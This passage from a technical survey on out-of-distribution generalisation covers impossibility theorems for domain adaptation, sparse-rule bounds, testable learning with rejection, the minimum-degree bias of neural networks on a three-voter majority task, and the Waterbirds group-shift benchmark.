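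Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use the ratio to bound the number of labels a learner needs. They assume that the class contains the true rule. Let d be the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. For threshold rules it is 1, since no threshold rule gives label 1 to the smaller of two inputs and 0 to the larger. Then there is a constant C such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class that fits m source examples has a target error of at most ε, provided that

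m ≥ C · d / (ε ρ(ε)) · log( 1 / (δ ε ρ(ε)) ).

A function with a target error of at least ε is wrong on a set with target probability at least ε. By the definition of the ratio, this set has source probability at least ε ρ(ε), so the function's source error is at least that high. A classic bound gives a number of labelled source examples that is enough for every such function to get at least one wrong. Apart from the logarithm, this number is inversely proportional to the ratio. At a ratio of 0.005, the bound is more than 200 times as high as without a shift.

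When the gap is empty, the ratio is 0 for every ε up to 0.2 and the bound is infinite. For threshold rules and a gap from 0.4 to 0.6, no number of source labels can guarantee an error below 0.1, because a cut at 0.4 fits any sample. For a gap from 0.7 to 0.9, the ratio is still 0, but an ordinary sample is enough to bring the error close to 0.

This is because the ratio covers all sets of inputs, while the proof needs only the sets on which a function in the class differs from the true rule. For threshold rules, these are the intervals that start or end at 0.5. With the gap from 0.7 to 0.9, the least favourable interval runs from 0.5 to 0.9. It has target probability 0.4 and source probability 0.25, a ratio of 0.625, so the bound rises by a factor of only 1.6, apart from the logarithm. With the gap from 0.4 to 0.6, the interval from 0.5 to 0.6 has source probability 0, so the restricted ratio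 is also 0. A zero ratio over all sets therefore makes every sample size insufficient only if the class contains functions that fit the source and differ on the missing inputs.

### Impossibility theorems

Unlabelled target inputs would show where the gap is, but not the labels there. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) ask what else a learner with labelled source data and unlabelled target data would need. They consider three assumptions: that the two input distributions are similar, that some function in the class has low error on both domains, and that covariate shift holds. They prove that covariate shift and only one of the other two assumptions are not enough for any algorithm without target labels.

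Pairs of small problems show how a learner can fail under covariate shift. In the first pair, the source and target input distributions are not similar. The source is uniform between 0 and 0.4, with every label 0, and the target is uniform between 0.6 and 1. The true threshold is 0.5 in one problem and 1 in the other. Covariate shift holds in both, and in each problem one threshold rule is right everywhere. The learner receives the same data in both problems, but the target labels are all 1 when the threshold is 0.5 and all 0 when it is 1. As in Zhao's proof, the learner's two target errors therefore add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more.

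The closely spaced points in the example that Redko and colleagues retell show why the learner also needs a function that works on both domains. The odd-numbered points form the source and the even-numbered points form the target. The source labels are all 0. Suppose the target labels are all 1 in one problem and all 0 in the other. Covariate shift holds in both problems, and a threshold rule can barely distinguish the two input distributions. The learner again receives the same data in both problems, so the target errors of whatever rule it chooses again add up to 1. A threshold rule that suits both domains exists only when the target labels are 0, and the learner cannot find out whether they are.

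Ben David and colleagues also show that reweighting the source towards the target can greatly improve the result on one task and badly damage it on another, although the training data for the two tasks are indistinguishable. For example, suppose a learner can only label everything 0 or label everything 1. In the source, 60% of inputs are of type a, with label 0, and 40% are of type b, with label 1. In the target, 20% are of type b and 80% are of type c, which the source lacks. ERM chooses 0, the more common label in the source. Reweighting gives type a zero weight, so it chooses 1. This cuts the target error from 1 to 0 if type c has label 1, but raises it from 0.2 to 0.8 if type c has label 0.

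Where learning is possible, it can still require a very large sample. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that the total sample size a learner needs grows without limit as the number of possible inputs increases, even under strong assumptions about how source and target are related and when a small class contains a correct rule for the target. In some settings, however, most of the sample can be unlabelled target inputs, and the learner needs no more labelled data than in ordinary learning.

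In *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a more recent result for any class of at least three functions with labels 0 and 1. The possible inputs form an infinite list, and the target gives each of them positive probability. They show that there is a source distribution, covering infinitely many inputs, such that for every learner and every sample size, some true rule in the class makes the learner's target error exceed a fixed positive level with probability at least one half.

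Since there are only two labels, at least two of any three functions in the class agree at each input, so some pair, f and g, agree on infinitely many inputs. If the source contains only inputs on which f and g agree, the learner cannot distinguish f from g using any sample. The two functions differ on a set with target probability p. By Zhao's argument, for every sample, the learner's target error is at least p/2 when the true function is f or when it is g. For at least one of these two functions, the error is therefore at least p/2 with probability at least 1/2.

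Having two functions in the class isn't enough for such a theorem, because a single label distinguishes the constant functions 0 and 1. The theorem also doesn't apply to every incomplete source. Its proof uses a source chosen to suit the class, and the gap from 0.7 to 0.9 causes no problem for threshold rules. Yang, Li and colleagues show that if the class is finite and the source gives every input positive probability, some finite sample size is enough whichever function in the class is true.

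They also discuss strings of symbols, where the labels of short strings can determine those of longer ones. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and keeps track only of its current state. If an automaton with at most q states computes the true rule, the labels of all strings up to length 2q − 2 determine the labels of all others. With ten states, strings up to length 18 are enough to determine the labels of the infinitely many longer ones. For linear context-free grammars, a richer class, a sufficient length also exists for each grammar size, but no program can compute an upper bound on that length for every size.

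Such results depend on the order in which the labels arrive. For any class of more than two functions on infinitely many inputs, and any number M, there are M inputs whose labels fit two of the functions equally well. A learner may be able to identify an automaton from all short strings but not from a larger, badly chosen set.

### Rules that use few features

Source and target data often match in some respects and not in others. Aaronson and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs in which the top-left pixel always happens to be red, and then receives photographs in which that pixel is yellow. Without augmentation, all the yellow-pixel photographs are unreachable, yet nobody would expect the classifier to fail on them.

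A rule can fit the training data perfectly and still fail on the target data. Let x1 be 0 or 1 depending on the animal, and let x2 be 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one. The true rule is x1. The rule x1 XOR x2 gives 1 when exactly one of the two features is 1. When x2 is 0, as it is throughout the source data, this rule gives the same answer as x1 and so fits equally well. When x2 is 1, it gives the opposite answer and gets every photograph wrong, even if cats and dogs are as common as before.

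Aaronson and colleagues suggest preferring *sparse* rules, which depend on few features. In their theorem, inputs have n features, the true rule uses at most k of them, and the learner chooses among rules that use at most k. Let A be the set of features that the true rule or the learned rule uses. If these features have the same joint distribution in source and target, a learned rule that fits the source sample has a target error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, however much the other features change. The number of source examples must be at least

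C · (d + k log n) / ε · log( 1 / (δε) ),

where d is now the VC dimension of the rules on any k given features. The term k log n is the cost of not knowing which features matter, and it rises slowly: going from 100 features to 10,000 only doubles it. The proof relies on the fact that neither rule depends on anything outside A. How often the two disagree is therefore the same in both domains.

If k is 1, the class doesn't contain the XOR rule. Only x1 fits the source, so it determines the label of every photograph with a yellow pixel, even though the unreachable mass is 1. If k is 2, both rules are in the class. The theorem then gives a guarantee for a learner that picked x1, since A contains only x1, but not for one that picked the XOR rule, since A then includes x2, whose distribution has changed. A learner can use unlabelled target data to check the features of its own rule, but not those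 of the true rule, because it doesn't know which features the true rule uses.

The match on A does not have to be exact. If the weight ratio for the features in A is at least r, the same guarantee holds with about 1/r times as many labels. Restricting the ratio to these features makes it much more useful, because a missing pixel colour that neither rule uses no longer affects it.

A rule may be sparse in one description of the inputs and not in another. Suppose the listed features are z = x1 XOR x2 and x2. The XOR rule then uses one feature, z, while the true rule uses two. Aaronson and colleagues trace this problem to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle of 1946, in which an invented colour word means green before a certain date and blue afterwards. They reduce the dependence on the description by extending the theorem to rules that depend on a few directions in the input space,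 so that rotating the axes makes no difference. But replacing x1 with z is not a rotation, so the extended theorem still favours the XOR rule if z is the listed feature, and someone still has to decide which features are basic.

They also used 2024 US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained logistic regression on four fifths of a sample of 81,451 people in California, and tested it on the remaining fifth and on 58,797 people in Texas. The records had 711 columns, of which only 287 came from the features the benchmark's designers chose for this task. A penalty on the weights controlled how many columns the model used.

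| Columns used, on average | Accuracy on unseen Californians | Accuracy in Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 672 | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The accuracies are averages over the two classes. The Californian results give no reason to avoid the densest model, which lost more than nine percentage points in Texas. This fits the theory, and the denser models did use columns whose distributions differed more between the states. But the penalty limits the size of the weights as well as their number. Between the last two rows the model gained only 30 columns but lost 5.6 points in Texas, so larger weights may explain part of the fall. Aaronson and colleagues compared the columns one at a time rather than jointly, and they don't know which features the true rule uses, so they present the result as an association, not a test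 of the theorem.

### Certifying a classifier or rejecting the target

Another approach is to let the learner decline. In the model of Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, a learner receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and either outputs a classifier or rejects the target. It must meet two conditions, each with high probability:

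- If it outputs a classifier, the target error of that classifier is at most ε.
- If the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs, it outputs a classifier.

In the basic version, the only assumption about the target is that the true rule belongs to the class. The target may have any gaps or concentrations.

One of their algorithms uses a slightly larger version of the disagreement region. It has three steps.

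1. Use ERM on enough source data to find a function f̂ that differs from the true rule on at most a small share ε′ of the source.
2. Find all inputs on which two functions in the class disagree, even though each differs from f̂ on at most ε′ of the source.
3. Measure the share of unlabelled target inputs in this region. Output f̂ if the share is small enough, and reject the target otherwise.

The first condition holds because the true rule is within ε′ of f̂. Wherever f̂ is wrong, it disagrees with the true rule, so two functions close to f̂ disagree and the input lies in the region. If few target inputs lie there, f̂ makes few errors on the target. The second condition holds only if the region has a low probability under the source. Otherwise, the algorithm would reject even a target identical to the source.

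On the number line, suppose f̂ is the cut at 0.5, ε′ is 0.0125, and the algorithm accepts if at most 5% of target inputs fall in the region. With the gap from 0.7 to 0.9, the cut can move by 0.01 either way before it disagrees with f̂ on more than ε′ of the source. The region runs from 0.49 to 0.51 and contains 2% of the target, so the algorithm accepts, although 20% of the target lies in the gap. With the gap from 0.4 to 0.6, the region runs from 0.39 to 0.61 and contains 22% of the target, so the algorithm rejects, even though f̂ happens to be exactly right. A rejection shows only that the data cannot rule out a large error.

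The method fails when very different rules are nearly indistinguishable on the source. Klivans and colleagues give an example with halfspaces, which label an input by which side of a plane it is on. The source is a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, and the plane is at distance √d from the origin in an unknown direction. A source input is typically about √d from the origin, but it almost never lies that far out in any given direction. Nearly every source input therefore has the same label, and two such halfspaces in opposite directions disagree on at most a fraction 2e^(−d/2) of the source, which is about 4 × 10⁻²² for d = 100. Yet every input at distance √d or more is on the far side of some possible plane, so the disagreement region covers a constant share of the source. The learner would need exponentially many examples to shrink it.

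Their remedy treats this case separately. If the source sample contains both labels, the learner can locate the plane accurately and use the disagreement region. If it contains only one label, the learner outputs that label for every input and checks the *moments* of the target, which are averages of products of the coordinates. If the low-order moments match those of the Gaussian, the target can't have much probability far out in any one direction, so the constant answer is nearly always right. This takes d^(O(log 1/ε)) examples, far fewer than exponential in d when d is large and ε is fixed.

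No such remedy exists for some classes, such as the monotone functions of d binary features, whose label never falls from 1 to 0 when a feature rises. Known algorithms learn these from a uniform source in time that grows roughly as 2 to the power √d, but Klivans and colleagues prove that any algorithm that also certifies its result on the target needs time exponential in d. The same holds for convex sets under a Gaussian source. If no function in the class fits both domains, no certificate can avoid an additional error proportional to λ, the lowest sum of source and target errors that a single function in the class can achieve.

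The second condition is also weak. It guarantees acceptance only when the target has the same input distribution as the source, so a learner could reject every real shift and still satisfy it. In *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024) construct learners that must also accept broad families of shifted targets. One of their algorithms, for intersections of halfspaces, checks whether too much of the target lies near the boundary of the learned rule and otherwise tolerates targets quite unlike the source.

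Their method is based on *localized discrepancy*, the largest amount by which f̂ and any function f close to it disagree more often on the target than on the source. With the gap from 0.4 to 0.6 and f̂ at 0.5, the functions that fit the source are the cuts from 0.4 to 0.6. Each disagrees with f̂ on at most 0.1 of the target, so the localized discrepancy is 0.1, half the size of the disagreement region. A user who could tolerate an error of 0.15 would get a classifier from a discrepancy test but not from the region test. The older discrepancy distance compares all pairs of functions in the class. It is 0.2 even for the gap from 0.7 to 0.9, because the cuts at 0.7 and 0.9 disagree only inside that gap, although neither comes close to fitting the source.

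When only part of the target is uncertain, rejecting all of it can discard inputs that the learner could classify correctly. *PQ learning*, an older model, lets the learner abstain on some inputs and classify the rest, as long as it would abstain on few source inputs. With the gap from 0.4 to 0.6, the learner could abstain inside the gap and classify the other 80% of the target correctly. It would not abstain on any source inputs, because none fall in the gap. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that the only known algorithms for PQ learning rely on subroutines that are computationally hard even for simple classes.

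### Distance from the training data

Many practical systems abstain on inputs far from the training data, but distance alone does not show whether the source determines an input's label. On the number line, the input 0.8 in the gap from 0.7 to 0.9 and the input 0.5 in the gap from 0.4 to 0.6 are both 0.1 away from the nearest source input. Under threshold rules, the source determines the label at 0.8 but not at 0.5.

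In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) found that distance can even be misleading. They trained models on 1,200 values of sin(x² + y²), at points within a quarter circle between 1 and 2.2 from the origin, and tested them at distances of 2.2 to 4. The function depends only on u = x² + y² and repeats whenever u increases by 2π. Anyone who knows this can subtract 2π from u, once or twice, and check whether the result falls within the training range. It did for 56.3% of the test points, so the training data already contain the answers for those points.

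The test points with a counterpart in the training data were farther from that data than the others, with an average distance to the nearest training point of 1.16 against 0.82. This is because test points within about 2.7 of the origin lie just beyond the training data but have no counterpart in it, while those between about 2.7 and 3.3 do have one. A distance-based detector therefore gives a stronger warning about many of the points whose values the data determine. An ensemble of six neural networks was no better as a guide, since its members' predictions differed more on the points with a counterpart (0.78 against 0.57) and its errors were large on both groups.

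Rocha and colleagues studied a single artificial function with a convenient period, so the reversal may be unusual. For the smooth functions that Adcock and colleagues studied, distance matters, because the size of the region to which one can extrapolate depends on the smoothness. The 56.3% figure also holds only for the class of functions of u with period 2π. The training data would determine none of the distant values if the class contained every continuous function of x and y, and all of them if it contained only sin(x² + y²), the formula that a search program recovered from the training data.

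## Three voters: which answer training picks when the data leave it open

Training may never find a bad minimiser even if one exists, so the worst errors on the ring and the number line could happen but won't necessarily. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, starts from small random weights and changes them step by step to lower the loss. Where it stops depends on the architecture, the starting point and the step size. If it reliably stopped at functions that are also right on unreachable inputs, the existence of bad minimisers would do no harm.

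In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) tested this by training networks on one part of a domain until they fitted it almost perfectly, then looking at their answers on the part left out. They call this setting *generalisation on the unseen*. Their simplest example is a majority vote among three voters.

### The functions that fit

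Let x1, x2 and x3 be the votes, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. The majority is

Maj = (x1 + x2 + x3 − x1x2x3) / 2,

which equals +1 if at least two voters say yes and −1 otherwise. In the training data, voters 1 and 2 never both vote no. This leaves out two of the eight possible combinations, (no, no, yes) and (no, no, no), and the majority is no in both. There is no augmentation, so if all eight combinations are equally common in the target, the unreachable mass is 1/4.

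The product (1 − x1)(1 − x2) is 0 whenever voter 1 or voter 2 votes yes, and 4 when both vote no. The functions that fit the training data are therefore exactly those of the form

f = Maj + (a + b·x3)(1 − x1)(1 − x2),

where a and b can be any numbers. On the two unseen combinations f equals −1 + 4(a + b·x3), so a suitable choice of a and b gives any pair of answers.

Abbe and colleagues found that several architectures learn a function close to the one with the lowest *degree profile*. The degree of a term is the number of votes it multiplies, so x1x3 has degree 2. The degree profile lists the sum of the squared coefficients at each degree, starting with the highest. The lower of two profiles has the smaller number at the first place where they differ. The majority function's profile is (1/4, 0, 3/4, 0), for degrees 3, 2, 1 and 0.

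Multiplying out f gives x1x2x3 the coefficient b − 1/2, so the cubic term vanishes if b = 1/2. The squared coefficients at degree 2 then add up to a² + 1/2, which is smallest if a = 0. The result is

g = (x1 + x2 + 2x3 − x1x3 − x2x3) / 2,

with the profile (0, 1/2, 3/2, 0).

| Voters 1 and 2 | Voter 3 | Majority | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both yes | yes or no | +1 | +1 |
| One yes, one no | yes | +1 | +1 |
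| One yes, one no | no | −1 | −1 |
| Both no (unseen) | yes | −1 | +1 |
| Both no (unseen) | no | −1 | −3 |

So g fits every seen vote, but its sign is wrong for (no, no, yes). Its sign follows voter 3 unless voters 1 and 2 both say yes. This rule matches the majority on the training data, where voters 1 and 2 either both say yes or disagree and leave the decision to voter 3. Both rules depend on all three votes, so a preference for sparse rules would not decide between them.

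A different restriction would give the right answer on both unseen combinations. Abbe and colleagues note that reversing every vote reverses the majority. A learner limited to functions with this property would get (no, no, yes) and (no, no, no) right because the training data contain their reverses, (yes, yes, no) and (yes, yes, yes).

### Why low degree is cheap

Abbe and colleagues added 37 voters whose votes made no difference and trained four kinds of model on 32,768 examples. None recovered the majority function. A random features model learned g, and a transformer came close to it. The other two, a network with four hidden layers and a very wide network with one hidden layer, learned a mixture of g and the majority function.

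For the random features model there is a proof. The model computes

f(x) = Σ aᵢ · σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ),

where σ is a fixed nonlinear function, the wᵢ and bᵢ are random and stay fixed, and training changes only the aᵢ. Starting from zero, gradient descent finds the fit with the smallest sum of squared aᵢ. With d voters, the squared coefficient of a degree-k term in a random feature is on average proportional to 1/dᵏ. Producing such a term with coefficient c therefore costs about c²·dᵏ in squared weights. Leaving out constant factors, the two functions cost

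- majority: d³/4 + 3d/4
- g: d²/2 + 3d/2

With 40 voters these are 16,030 and 860, but with three voters both are 9, so on this rough scale the preference for g comes entirely from the irrelevant voters.

The theorem holds in the limit of many features and many voters, and only for some choices of σ. ReLU, a popular choice that replaces negative numbers with zero, has a weaker bias that does not necessarily favour a cubic term over a quartic one. This doesn't matter here because the alternatives to the cubic term are quadratic.

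Abbe and colleagues also prove a version of this result for two types of linear network when one vote is always yes in training. Such a vote acts like a constant. If the initial weights are tiny, the last layer's bias term trains much faster than the weights on that vote, and the trained network's output barely depends on the vote. The evidence for transformers is experimental.

### Where the bias weakens

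*Leakage* measures how far a network departs from the lowest-degree function. If it learns (1 − α)·g + α·Maj, the leakage is α and the network's score for (no, no, yes) is 1 − 2α, so the label is wrong until α exceeds one half. On a related task, Abbe and colleagues found that larger learning rates increased the leakage of the network with four hidden layers, but never above one half.

Some transformers lost the bias. Abbe and colleagues tested a version in which each position receives information only from earlier positions and has no explicit marker of its place. The task was to multiply two votes, one of which was always yes in training. The leakage was 0.55 and 0.47 in two of the eight arrangements, and at most 0.15 in the others. The bias can also disappear when there are few irrelevant votes, as the cost formula suggests.

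In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) repeated the three-voter test. An ordinary transformer labelled all the seen votes and 60.1% of the unseen ones correctly, with a standard deviation of 22.3 points over five random seeds. The function g would score 50% on the unseen votes. Four runs at 50% and one at 100% would give a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 22.4 points, so probably only one run found the right labels. The mean squared error was 0.35, whereas g would have an error of 1 if all votes were equally common in the test. That suggests a typical leakage of about 0.4, much closer to the tipping point than the small leakage that Abbe and colleagues saw.

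The result was clearer when the target was the product of two votes and the training data again had no examples where both were no. The lowest-degree function that fits the training data is x1 + x2 − 1, which gives −3 for two noes, while the correct product is +1. All five runs scored 0% on the unseen votes.

Ma and colleagues then changed the bias. In a transformer, attention scores determine how much each position draws on the others. They added a *mask*, a table of adjustable numbers that shifts these scores, and initially set it to favour combining the three relevant votes evenly. All five runs then got every seen and unseen vote right. A mask with random starting values scored 60.0% on the unseen votes, so the extra parameters weren't the reason. Setting the network's ordinary attention weights to produce the same pattern at the start helped little (64% and 70% with two methods), because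 training largely erased the pattern. But the mask's designer has to know which votes belong together, and the training data don't contain that information.

Other recent work describes the bias in terms of *sensitivity*, the number of single-vote changes that would alter the result. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves a bias towards low sensitivity in transformers with random weights, and reports that it persists after training. With three voters, this bias favours the same wrong label, because the average sensitivity is 1.25 for the sign of g, 1.5 for the majority, and 1.5 or more for the other two ways to label the unseen votes. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) gives a guarantee for low-degree functions, assuming an idealised learner that finds solutions where small changes to the weights barely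 affect the loss. A preference for low-degree functions helps when the true rule has a low degree, but the majority rule has degree 3.

### Larger numbers and longer inputs

The lowest degree is a less reliable guide when inputs can take values other than yes and no. In *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024) consider a learner that has to multiply two numbers, at least one of which is 1 in every training example. On the training data, the product equals x1 + x2 − 1, so a learner with the minimum-degree bias would compute 3 × 4 as 6. They prove that random features models behave this way if the random weights are small enough.

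With weights of the usual size, the rule can fail even when the correct answer is always 1. Suppose the input x1 is always 1 in training and every other input takes at least three values. With σ(z) = (1 + z)², the model converges to 0.4·x1 + 0.6 as the numbers of features and inputs grow, although the constant 1 has a lower degree. In the paper's experiments, transformers sometimes learned the lowest-degree function and sometimes a higher-degree one.

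The bias also helps explain why networks trained on short problems often fail on longer ones. Abbe and colleagues treat the number of noes as the length of an input. If the training data contain every vote with at most r noes, exactly one function of degree r or less fits them. For the product of three votes and r = 1, this function is x1 + x2 + x3 − 2. With two noes it gives −3, but the product is +1. The errors grow quickly. For the product of 15 votes and r = 6, the mean squared error is more than nine million.

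What counts as low degree depends on the architecture, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization*. In one version of the simplified attention model they analyse, every pair of positions has its own weight. Training on short inputs doesn't change the weights between later positions, and these end up at zero. In another version, the weight depends only on the distance between two positions, so the model can reuse at later positions what it learned from short inputs. Both versions minimise the degree profile, but each uses its own set of building blocks instead of products of votes.

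### Towards a constant

A network might also fall back on a safe guess when an input is unlike its training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as this difference grows, predictions often move towards the *optimal constant solution*, the single output with the lowest average training loss. For squared loss this is the mean label, and for a classifier that outputs probabilities it is the frequency of each class.

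They tested this on eight datasets of images and text. To measure the shift, they trained a small classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. The more easily it could tell them apart, the closer the main network's predictions were to the constant prediction. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the output came mostly from the constants that the network adds at each layer. Those constants alone gave nearly the optimal constant solution. Adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to fool the network, were among the exceptions.

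For the three voters, the two tendencies conflict. Four of the six seen combinations have label +1 and two have −1, so the best constant prediction is 1/3. A network that fell back on this constant would wrongly answer yes to both unseen combinations. The function that fits the seen votes and gives 1/3 on the others has a = 1/3 and b = 0, so it keeps the cubic term that the minimum-degree bias removes.

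The two findings probably apply to different kinds of novelty. Each unseen vote differs from some seen vote in a single place, a difference that hardly stands out among 40 voters. Kang and colleagues used inputs that look unfamiliar, such as noisy photographs and sketches. They say they cannot yet characterise when the reversion occurs, so it isn't clear what to expect for inputs between these two kinds.

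Reversion may also change a classifier's confidence more than its labels. If all classes are equally common, the constant gives them equal probability, and even a weak remaining signal can decide the label. Kang and colleagues use this by letting a model abstain. The model predicts the reward for each choice, which is 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class has an average reward of −3.5, so a model that reverts to the constant abstains.

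### Fifty networks that differ only in their random seed

The same inductive bias can lead to different functions on different training runs. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained the same image classifier 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. The networks were almost equally accurate on held-out ImageNet photographs, with a mean of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated copies, the mean fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

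Networks with similar accuracy can also give different answers. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual settings, all the networks scored close to 25.9%, but pairs of them disagreed on the labels of 50.9% of the pictures on average, compared with 24.5% for ImageNet pictures of the same classes. Part of the increase is expected, because networks that are usually wrong can choose many different wrong labels. Runs of a larger model with far more pretraining data also disagreed more on ObjectNet than on ImageNet (25.3% against 9.4%), even though they all started from the same pretrained weights.

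Disagreement between seeds suggests that the training data leave the labels open, but seeds can also agree when the labels are open. On the product of two votes, for example, all five of Ma and colleagues' runs gave the same wrong answer, even though the data did not require it.

Retraining with new seeds explores only the functions that training tends to reach. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (*Predicting is not Understanding*, 2022) searched more widely by training several models together and penalising them for responding to the same changes in an input. A second penalty discouraged them from responding to changes that never occur in natural images. On questions about pictures, three such models gave the same answers to most of the training and validation questions while relying on different parts of the picture. Teney and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the source data can't identify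 the best model for shifted data without further assumptions.

### Almost every new picture is unreachable

Another objection is that the idea also covers cases where ERM works. Training sets are finite, and a new photograph of a clock is not a crop or recolouring of any clock in the training set. Strictly speaking, nearly all test pictures are therefore unreachable, even if they come from the source. Yet ERM works well on them. A small vision transformer that Ma and colleagues trained labelled 94% of the test pictures correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

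The premise is largely true. In *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) trained a network to recognise which of 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of one class an augmented copy came from. They did this for each of the ten classes. On new copies the network was right more than 99.5% of the time, so augmentations of different pictures hardly overlap.

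This also weakens the argument for contrastive pretraining, which worked on the ring because augmentations overlapped. Without overlap, the contrastive loss doesn't depend on which pictures end up near each other. Saunshi and colleagues prove that, for any encoder, there is then a way to reassign the features among the pictures that doesn't raise the loss but leaves a linear classifier little better than chance. The proof assumes two equally common classes and far fewer features than pictures.

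The paper illustrates this with strings of +1s and −1s whose label depends only on the first few entries. Augmentation shrinks the other entries by a random factor but keeps their signs, so the signs in every copy still identify the original string.

| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed to be good | 4.939 | 100% |
| Constructed to be bad | 4.939 | 50% |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
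| Two-layer network with a penalty on large weights | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The linear encoder has the highest loss of the five but almost perfect accuracy, because it can't represent most of the bad solutions. Saunshi and colleagues found a similar pattern with real images when they added a few pseudorandom pixels that identified each picture. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer used these pixels to reach a low contrastive loss, but their features were almost useless for classification. A convolutional network, which combines neighbouring pixels, didn't use them and still classified well.

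*A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (HaoChen and Ma, 2022) develops a theory that accounts for the encoder's architecture. An encoder of limited capacity recovers the groupings of the data that suit its architecture and ignores many others, so it needs far fewer features than there are clusters. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that if the training pairs, no matter how many there are, are not diverse enough, the contrastive objective fails to recover the structure behind the data unless the architecture restricts the solutions.

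ERM therefore needs a suitable bias even for new pictures from the source. But reachability depends on the whole source distribution, not on a particular sample. The source covers sketches of clocks, so more training data will include examples closer to a new one.

Labelled source data also test the bias on such pictures. If an architecture generalises badly from some sketches to others, the developer can detect this with held-out sketches and choose another architecture. But the developer can't use held-out sketches to check whether an architecture generalises correctly to photographs. In the three-voter example, every function that fits the training data also gets a perfect score on held-out votes from the source, whatever its values of a and b.

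### What reachability predicts without the bias

For the three voters, the unreachable mass puts the target error of any fit between 0 and 1/4, and no amount of source data can narrow that range. The bias determines where in the range the error falls.

| Bias | (no, no, yes) | (no, no, no) | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing all votes reverses the result | no | no | 0 |
| Lowest degree profile | yes | no | 1/8 |
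| Best constant on unseen votes | yes | yes | 1/4 |

The bias also determines how much a new label helps. Suppose the learner chooses the lowest degree profile. Adding (no, no, yes) to the training data with its correct label gives a fit with a = −1/2 and b = 1/2, which scores (no, no, no) at −5. That score is far too low, but its sign is right, so the target error falls to 0. Adding (no, no, no) with its correct label instead makes a and b both 1/2 and raises the score for (no, no, yes) from +1 to +3. The label there is still wrong, by a wider margin, and the target error remains 1/8. Either addition reduces the unreachable mass from 1/4 to 1/8.

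## Birds on unfamiliar backgrounds: groups missing from the training data

In the three-voter example, every voter voted both ways somewhere in the training data, and only some combinations of votes were missing. A training set of photographs can have the same kind of gap. It may include many seabirds and many forests, but few or no seabirds in a forest.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds benchmark to study this. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (forest). The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds (all other species). In the training data, 95% of the birds of each type are on the matching background.

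| Group | Training pictures | Share | Label from the background alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | right |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | wrong |

In the test data, each type of bird is equally common on both backgrounds. The usual score is *worst-group accuracy*, the model's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

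### When waterbirds on land are rare

Sagawa and colleagues trained without augmentation, so the reachable set contains only the pictures the source can produce. These include waterbirds on land, though they are rare. A rule that uses only the background mislabels 240 of the 4,795 training pictures, so it isn't a minimiser if the network can do better. With unlimited data, a flexible minimiser would label all four groups correctly.

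The training data contained only 56 pictures of waterbirds on land, which is far from unlimited data. Sagawa and colleagues used ERM to fine-tune a ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained on ImageNet. The network labelled every training picture correctly, including those 56, but its worst-group accuracy on the test data was only 60.0%. It had probably memorised many of the rare pictures without learning a rule that covers new ones.

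*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

minimise over f: max over groups g of E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from group g.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and updates the network on the weighted loss. A simpler method gives every group the same total weight from the start. As with importance weighting, neither method changes the minimisers when the network can fit every training picture.

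A strong penalty on large weights prevents a perfect fit, so the network gets some pictures wrong, and the objective determines which ones.

| Training | Worst group, training data | Worst group, test data |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, usual penalty | 100% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO, usual penalty | 100% | 76.9% |
| ERM, strong penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 97.5% | 84.6% |

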